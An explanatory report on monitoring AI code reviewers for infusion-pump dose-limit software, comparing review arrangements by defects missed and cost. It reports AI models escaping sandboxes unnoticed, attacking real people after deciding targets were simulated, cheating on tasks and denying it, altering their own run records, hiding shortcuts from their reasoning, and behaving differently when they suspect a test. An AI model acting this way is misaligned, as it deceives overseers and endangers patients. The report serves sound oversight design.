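The 45% figure comes from the weakest of the simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can do) and from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. It excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Out of 100 runs, the model would have made about 36 attempts and escaped unnoticed in about 16. The newest model in the study, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, succeeded in 32% of its attempts. The monitor saw only the models' actions, not their reasoning, but it caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

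The first two properties will probably keep weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their base model predicts text better, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. These are all ordinary ways to improve a model, so monitorability may decline even if no developer wants it to.

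AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### When a model suspects a test

The 96% figure comes from an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily believe that it is. But if the thought changes what the model does, its behavior in the test is a poor guide to its behavior in real use, where it may have less reason to suspect a test.

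Suppose a company runs 500 such tests and sees no misconduct. At AISI's rate, the model would have considered the possibility of a test in 480 runs, leaving 20 in which it didn't. Seeing no misconduct in 20 runs is compatible with a misconduct rate as high as 14% (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the 500 tests are much weaker evidence than they seem of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI studied models that often think about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A company might therefore trust a test to rank two reviewer models, but not to predict how often either will misbehave.

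A model can also become reckless when it suspects it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model reviewing dose-limit code could be careless for the same reason if it mistook a real change for an exercise.

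Newer models behaved better in this scenario, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Anthropic has also looked for test awareness in its models' internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Buyers need to know whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, and by how much, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, similarly concludes that awareness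 of testing is much higher than before and that the evidence on its effects is mixed.

### What a reviewer's reasons can confirm

Suppose the pump company's AI reviewer approves the faster dose-entry screen and writes that it traced the warning through three files and found the order unchanged. It may have done that, or it may have reached its verdict some other way and given a plausible explanation without intending to deceive.

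Davies and Bearman describe monitoring of written reasoning as a chain of five conditions. The model must need the reasoning for complex work, people must be able to read it, and it must match the computation the model performed. The monitor must then catch harmful behavior, and do so better than a monitor that sees only actions. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes a related distinction in its title. A reviewing model's reasoning can help catch some kinds of misconduct without being a true record of how the model reached each verdict.

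An admission in the reviewing model's reasoning, such as a plan to skip the slow tests, is good evidence of a problem, but reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that the model examined the code.

Asking a model afterward whether it cheated in a review is unlikely to help much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

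The company has to confirm the work from other evidence. The record of opened files shows whether the reviewer loaded the file that defines the dose warning. If it never did, its claim to have traced the warning is false, however good the explanation is. Similarly, the test server's log can show whether a claim about tests is true.

The reviewer must not be able to edit these records, so the company should have the file server and the test server write them. ifeng reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own run records, although their reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

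Even when logs accurately show that a model opened the right file and ran every test, the model may not have noticed that the warning now appears too late. To find out how often this happens, the company needs changes for which it already knows the right answer.

### Planted defects

AISI built a monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, AISI ran it on examples that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some, AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums.

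A pump company can do the same with its reviewer. An engineer takes a correct change to the dose-entry screen and makes a second version in which delivery can start before the warning appears. The company sends both versions through its normal review queue, with merging blocked, and records what the reviewer reports.

The reviewer's response to the sound versions matters as much as its response to the faulty ones. A reviewer that objects to 18 of 20 faulty changes has 90% recall, but if it also objects to 15 of the 20 sound versions, it is mostly objecting to everything, and its recall is little evidence that it understood the code.

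Test awareness affects this check too, since a reviewer may examine a planted defect more carefully than a real change. Defects taken from the company's own history are less likely to look artificial than invented ones. The company can also compare how the reviewer handles planted and ordinary changes of similar size. If the reviewer typically opens 14 files for a planted change and six for an ordinary one, its measured recall probably overstates its recall in everyday work. If the logs look alike, the measurement is more trustworthy, though the model may still reason differently in the two cases.

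The company could also test the monitor by planting a false claim: it would delete the test run from a recorded session but leave in the claim that the tests passed. A monitor that compares the claim with the server's log should raise an alert every time, but one that reads only the reviewer's account may not.

### Penalizing what a model writes

Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing specific content in a model's reasoning during training, such as evidence of misconduct found by a monitor, can push the model to hide its bad intentions without changing its behavior.

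If a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as reporting a pass for tests that never ran, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by still taking it but not mentioning it in its reasoning. The second may be easier to learn, since the model keeps any reward from the shortcut.

In an invented example, the model takes 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty and discusses 900 of them in its reasoning. Afterward it takes 550 and discusses 350, so the number it leaves out rises from 100 to 200. The penalty has reduced the total, but a team that relied on the reasoning would see only the fall from 900 to 350 and miss the increase in undiscussed shortcuts.

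For this reason, OpenAI keeps its monitors' flags out of the reward. In practice, nobody should train a model on its monitor's judgments of its reasoning. The monitor's findings can still prompt an investigation, a correction to a faulty training task, or a decision to withdraw the model.

The rule has a serious counterargument. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that process supervision, which trains a model on the steps of its reasoning as well as its answers, might improve safety. Future research could show that this is worth some loss of monitorability. That trade might make sense for a developer with other reliable ways to check a model, but it looks like a bad one for a company that buys a model to review code and depends on its reasoning to spot skipped work.

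Most pump companies will never train a frontier model, but they can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If an engineer keeps rewriting the reviewer's instructions until the monitor stops raising alerts, the reviewer may be doing better work or reporting less of it. Fewer alerts alone can't establish which, so before accepting the new instructions, the company should check that the logs contain more tests and that the reviewer finds more planted defects.

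### Cheating rates vary by model

How closely a company needs to watch a reviewer depends partly on which model it uses. Gray Swan's cheating rates, which ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, come from a tracker that the company launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these rates for models at both ends:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
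|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If these rates held for a company's 1,000 monthly reviews, Astra would cut corners in about eight and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 628. People could investigate eight cases by hand, but a company facing 628 would do better to choose another model. The rates will almost certainly differ in real code reviews, because the scenarios aren't code reviews and models may recognize them as tests, but they are a reasonable basis for deciding which models to try first.

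A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A model that reviews code reads what other people wrote, so the company needs both results. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, though it developed 12 of the tracker's new tests with Nvidia.

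A model with a low cheating rate may still be hard to monitor. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate in the tracker, but the original GPT-6 Astra solved the hardest problems in AISI's test without writing anything down. A company that chose GPT-6.2 Astra might have fewer cases of misconduct but find them harder to detect.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using measurements of monitors' performance to decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs. A company that buys its reviewer has to repeat those measurements whenever the supplier changes the model. The new version may cheat less but reveal less in its reasoning, or find more defects overall but miss a kind that the old one caught.

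Both versions should review the same planted defects, because totals don't show which defects each version missed. Suppose the old version finds 90 of 100 and the new one finds 85, missing eight that the old one caught and catching three that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time, so the overall difference could easily be chance. But if several of the eight involve lost dose warnings, the company has a reason to keep the old version on dose-limit code, or to put a person back on those reviews, while it plants more defects of that kind.

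## One safety-critical change under four review arrangements

Suppose the pump company changes how its pump limits a strong painkiller. The old hard limit was the same for every patient. The new one is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per hour, which is 8 milligrams an hour for an 80-kilogram adult and 0.8 for an 8-kilogram baby. The code calculates both correctly. But if a nurse enters the baby's weight as 80 by mistake, enters the dose and then corrects the weight to 8, the pump keeps the adult's limit, which is ten times too high for the baby.

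The company could handle this change in one of four ways:

- **Model only.** The model reviewer's approval merges the change, and nothing checks the review.
- **Later monitoring.** The approval still merges the change. Afterward, a monitor checks the reviewer's log and a second model reviews the code again.
- **Second model and a person.** The merge waits until a model from another developer and a qualified engineer have both approved the change.
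- **Full checks.** The merge also waits for tests traced to requirements and for static analysis or formal proof.

The comparison assumes that the company makes 1,000 changes a year to code like this and that 20 of them contain a dangerous defect. It also assumes that a model reviewer misses 10% of those defects and wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes. These figures and the other assumptions below are invented, and a real company would have to replace them with its own measurements.

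### What one reviewer lets through

If only the model has to approve a change, two dangerous defects a year reach the shared code (10% of 20). The model also raises 49 false alarms (5% of 980 sound changes), so 18 of its 67 objections, or about 27%, are right.

A 10% miss rate may be far too optimistic. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, judge 2,180 finished pieces of Python code. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model wrote for the same request. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. Three stricter ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No reviewer told the two versions apart in more than 19% of the pairs.

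This was a hard test because the wrong code came from agents that had already declared it finished, but a company that lets agents write its code will send its reviewer the same kind of work. The rates may still not carry over, because the models judged whole implementations rather than looking for a defect in a pull request. If the rates did carry over, a lenient reviewer would let through 15 to 19 of the pump company's 20 dangerous defects, and a strict one would reject about 400 to 570 sound changes.

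### Two models that miss the same defects

Suppose the company adds a second model that also misses 10% of dangerous defects. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it misses 10% of the two remaining defects a year, which leaves 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If it instead misses half of what the first model missed, one a year remains.

To discover this fivefold difference, the company has to test both models on the same planted defects and compare which ones each misses. Testing the models separately would show a 10% miss rate for each either way.

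Published figures suggest that models share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If the pump company's two reviewers had the same correlation, they would both miss about 2.9% of defects (0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.58 a year. This estimate is rough because judging AI output is only loosely similar to code review.

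For a small experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had apparently written the material, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors, but 69% of those that the Claude review in that pair had missed (65 of 94).

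The mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also couldn't check the Claude records against the model's raw output, and relied on software to match findings to the planted errors.

Choosing more accurate models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Song's summary.

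People also tend to make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed together more often than independent failures would explain. A few kinds of mistake accounted for most of the joint failures. Hatton later found that using several versions can still improve reliability when their failures aren't independent. For the pump company, too, halving the number of missed defects is well worth the price of a second review, even if the ideal calculation gave a 90% cut.

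The second model should object to code but not rewrite it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's review of code by GPT-5.5 fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. GPT-5.5's review of code by Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 3 and broke 13.

### A tired engineer

The engineer is there to catch what both models missed. For example, she may know that nurses often correct a patient's weight after entering a dose, a sequence both models might fail to test.

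If the two models share half their misses, one dangerous defect a year reaches the engineer. Assuming she catches 60% of these defects when she spends an hour on each change, 0.4 a year get past her. Assuming she catches 10% when she is tired and has only 12 minutes for each change, 0.9 a year get past her. The careful reviews take 1,000 hours a year and the hurried ones 200, but the hurried reviews take more time per defect caught, about 2,000 hours compared with 1,700.

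Her judgment will also be less independent if she reads two confident approvals first. The company could have her record her own verdict before she opens the models' reviews. This would take little extra effort and would show how often she finds something the models missed.

### What tests and proof add

A traced test is linked to the requirement it checks, so the company can see which requirements have no test. Suppose one requirement is that the dose limit must always match the weight on the screen. A test for it would enter a dose, change the weight and check the limit again. This test would expose the defect in the painkiller change. A formal proof could cover every order in which a nurse might enter the values.

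Neither tests nor proof helps if the requirement itself is wrong, for example if it gives 0.1 milligrams per kilogram where the doctors meant 0.01. Suppose a quarter of the remaining dangerous defects are of this kind, and tests and proof catch 90% of the others. With the careful engineer, 0.1 defects a year then come from wrong requirements and 0.03 from wrong code, a total of 0.13, or about one every eight years. With the tired engineer, the total is 0.29 a year.

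Most of the 0.13 comes from requirements, so writing more tests would barely reduce it. The company would gain more by having a pharmacist check the limits.

These results depend heavily on the first reviewer's miss rate. The lowest rate among Cuadron and Gupta's lenient reviewers was 77%. If the first reviewer missed 77% of dangerous defects and the second model missed 85% of those, about 13 would reach the engineer each year. The careful engineer would miss about five, and tests and proof would reduce that to 1.7. Even the full checks would then let through almost as many defects as the single model did under the original assumptions.

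### False alarms from two reviewers

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If the two models' false alarms are unrelated, they object to about 96 sound changes a year between them. If they share half of their false alarms, the total is about 74. Shared errors make a second reviewer less useful, but they also mean fewer false alarms to check. At half an hour each, 74 false alarms take about 37 hours a year, which is little compared with the engineer's 1,000 hours. The larger risk is that people may stop taking objections seriously, because only about one in five is right.

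False alarms are less of a burden when an agent handles them. Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected correct work by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the code working. At that rate, repairs prompted by 74 false alarms a year would break one or two working changes. The company therefore has to review every repair as if it were a new change.

### When a later check is soon enough

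Later monitoring is soon enough only if

time to alert + time for a person to respond + time to undo the change < shortest time to harm.

The table below covers two cases. In one, the server sends dose limits to hospital pumps once a day. In the other, a defect has already reached the pumps' own software. The half-hour alert matches the target OpenAI set for its own monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The other times are assumptions.

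| | Server | Pumps in use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to alert | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time for a person to respond | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time to undo the change | 15 minutes | 30 days |
| Total | 1 hour | About 30 days |
| Shortest time to harm | 8 hours, at the next download | Minutes |
| Is later monitoring enough? | Yes | No |

The server's seven-hour margin disappears if someone merges a change half an hour before the download, or if nobody handles a Friday evening alert until Monday. The company could protect the margin by letting pumps download only limits that the monitor has already cleared.

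A faster monitor would hardly help with the pumps in use. Suppose 1,000 pumps each deliver ten infusions a day and the defect affects one infusion in 10,000. The defect would then affect one infusion a day, or about 30 before the company can correct every pump. Cutting the time to alert from a day to half an hour would prevent about one of those 30.

Later monitoring can still protect pump software after the merge, as long as the company holds the release until someone has dealt with every alert.

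Delay also damages the codebase itself, because other changes build on the faulty one. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 successive requests and let them continue after undetected mistakes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 93.9% of requests when nothing they depended on was broken, but on only 69.1% when three or more earlier requests were still failing. Without outside help, agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests during the next request, depending on the model. A single message that verification had failed raised this to between 28% and 60%.

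Detailed feedback also helps, since one round that named the failing tests achieved about as much as three rounds of rejection without details. An alert on the painkiller change should therefore state that the limit stayed at 8 milligrams per hour when the weight changed to 8 kilograms.

### What running without oversight saves

The most obvious saving is time. A model review takes about 20 minutes, while a change can wait more than a day for a person to review it. The company also saves the engineer's 1,000 hours, more than half a working year.

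Computing costs less than people's time. At $20 a review, in the middle of Anthropic's price range, 1,000 reviews a year would cost $20,000. Reviewing every new upload, at an average of five per change, would raise that to $100,000. A second model would cost about as much as the first.

OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring adds roughly 20% overhead. At that rate, monitoring how both reviewers behave would add $8,000 to the $40,000 they cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass its monitoring costs on to customers, because the costs come from internal research, but a pump company that ran its own monitor would have to pay for it.

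The 20% figure covers only the search for misconduct. A second review to check the verdict costs the full amount whether it runs before or after the merge. Running it afterward saves only about 20 minutes per change, which is a poor reason to risk merging a dangerous defect into code that changes four times a working day.

People also have to read what the monitor finds. People at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week, according to Help Net Security. That rate would more than cover all 1,000 of the pump company's changes.

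The last saving is privacy, since each extra model or monitor may give another supplier a copy of confidential code.

### What it costs

The main harm comes from the two dangerous defects a year, plus any reviews in which the model skipped work unnoticed. The company also loses the evidence it would need after an accident. If a baby receives too much painkiller and the only record is "approved", investigators can't tell whether the reviewer never opened the file that handles weight corrections, which would call for better monitoring, or opened it and misjudged it, which would call for a better reviewer.

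A regulator would ask what evidence the company had that its reviewer could detect such a defect. Without planted defects, logs or a second opinion, the company could offer only its record of past releases, which may just reflect good luck.

For each review, the company should keep the exact model version, its instructions, the files it opened, the commands it ran, their results and the verdict. These records are cheap to store and may be impossible to reconstruct years later.

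### How long the supplier keeps the code

Under its data-retention terms, a supplier may keep the code longer than the company's confidentiality rules allow, yet delete the record of the review long before an investigator needs it.

Since releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept customers' inputs to its strongest models, and the models' outputs, for at least 30 days. It then deletes the data unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that detecting misuse requires comparing activity over time and across accounts, but that many companies, especially those in regulated industries, found the policy difficult.

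Anthropic's answer is to let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, an option it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, it is offering eligible customers temporary zero data retention for their own internal applications. But its Code Review product isn't available to organizations with zero data retention turned on.

OpenAI, by contrast, promised eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would not keep their prompts or the models' responses after processing a request. It was also testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI notes that some features may store data even with zero retention turned on, so customers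 still have to check which ones they use.

These systems monitor for misuse of the model, so a supplier that keeps every word for 30 days still won't notice that a review missed a dose-limit defect. The pump company needs its own archive whichever supplier it chooses, and should keep it for as long as the pumps are in use.

### Networks the supplier can't reach

Some companies develop safety-critical code on a network with no internet connection. A model on a supplier's servers can't review that code, so the company has to run a downloadable model on its own network. The supplier can't monitor the model there, which leaves all the monitoring to the company.

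Using a local model may not reduce quality much. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, the downloadable GLM-5.3-Flash completed 51.1% of the 20-request chains, close to GPT-6 Astra's 53.2%, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached 66.7%. As a reviewer, GLM-5.3-Flash belonged to the same lenient group as the Claude models. The company can also record everything a local model writes and probe its internal activity, which customers of a hosted model normally can't do.

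The company could install a downloadable model from another developer for a second opinion. It could also copy the logs to an outside monitor at intervals, but a weekly transfer could delay an alert by seven days. An alert that late might still come in time to stop a release, but not to protect a server already running the change.

### When the monitor is down

The company has to decide in advance whether merges stop when a review or monitor produces no result. With Anthropic's Code Review, merges continue by default. Once the company reaches its monthly spending cap, the product skips reviews and posts a comment explaining why.

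Suppose a spending cap stops reviews for the last three days of every month, so that 100 of the year's 1,000 changes get no review. About two of those 100 would contain a dangerous defect. A working reviewer would have missed 0.2 of these on average, so under the model-only arrangement the number of dangerous defects that get through each year rises from 2 to 3.8.

Merging dose-limit code should require a completed result for the exact version being merged, so that a crash, a timeout or an exhausted budget blocks the merge. A full working day's outage would delay only about four changes. If an urgent safety fix can't wait, two named people could approve the merge, as long as the company completes the missing checks before release.

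### The arrangements compared

The table uses the original assumptions of a careful engineer and two models that share half their misses and half their false alarms. Two further assumptions are that both models' conduct is monitored in any arrangement that uses two, and that tests and proofs take 500 hours a year to maintain.

| Arrangement | What it catches | Dangerous defects left per year | Yearly cost | Code it suits |
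|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | Defects the model recognizes | 2 | $20,000 and 25 hours | Internal tools and web pages that are easy to repair |
| Later monitoring | Also skipped work and some wrong approvals, but only after the merge | 1, plus 1 found late | $48,000 and 37 hours | Servers that the company can roll back before harm occurs |
| Second model and a person | The same problems before the merge, and some that need knowledge of how people use the device | 0.4 | $48,000 and about 1,040 hours | Safeguards that take effect at once, such as the code that starts an agent monitor |
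| Full checks | Also most remaining violations of written requirements | 0.13 | $48,000 and about 1,540 hours, plus analysis tools | Dose limits and other code whose failure can injure someone before a correction arrives |
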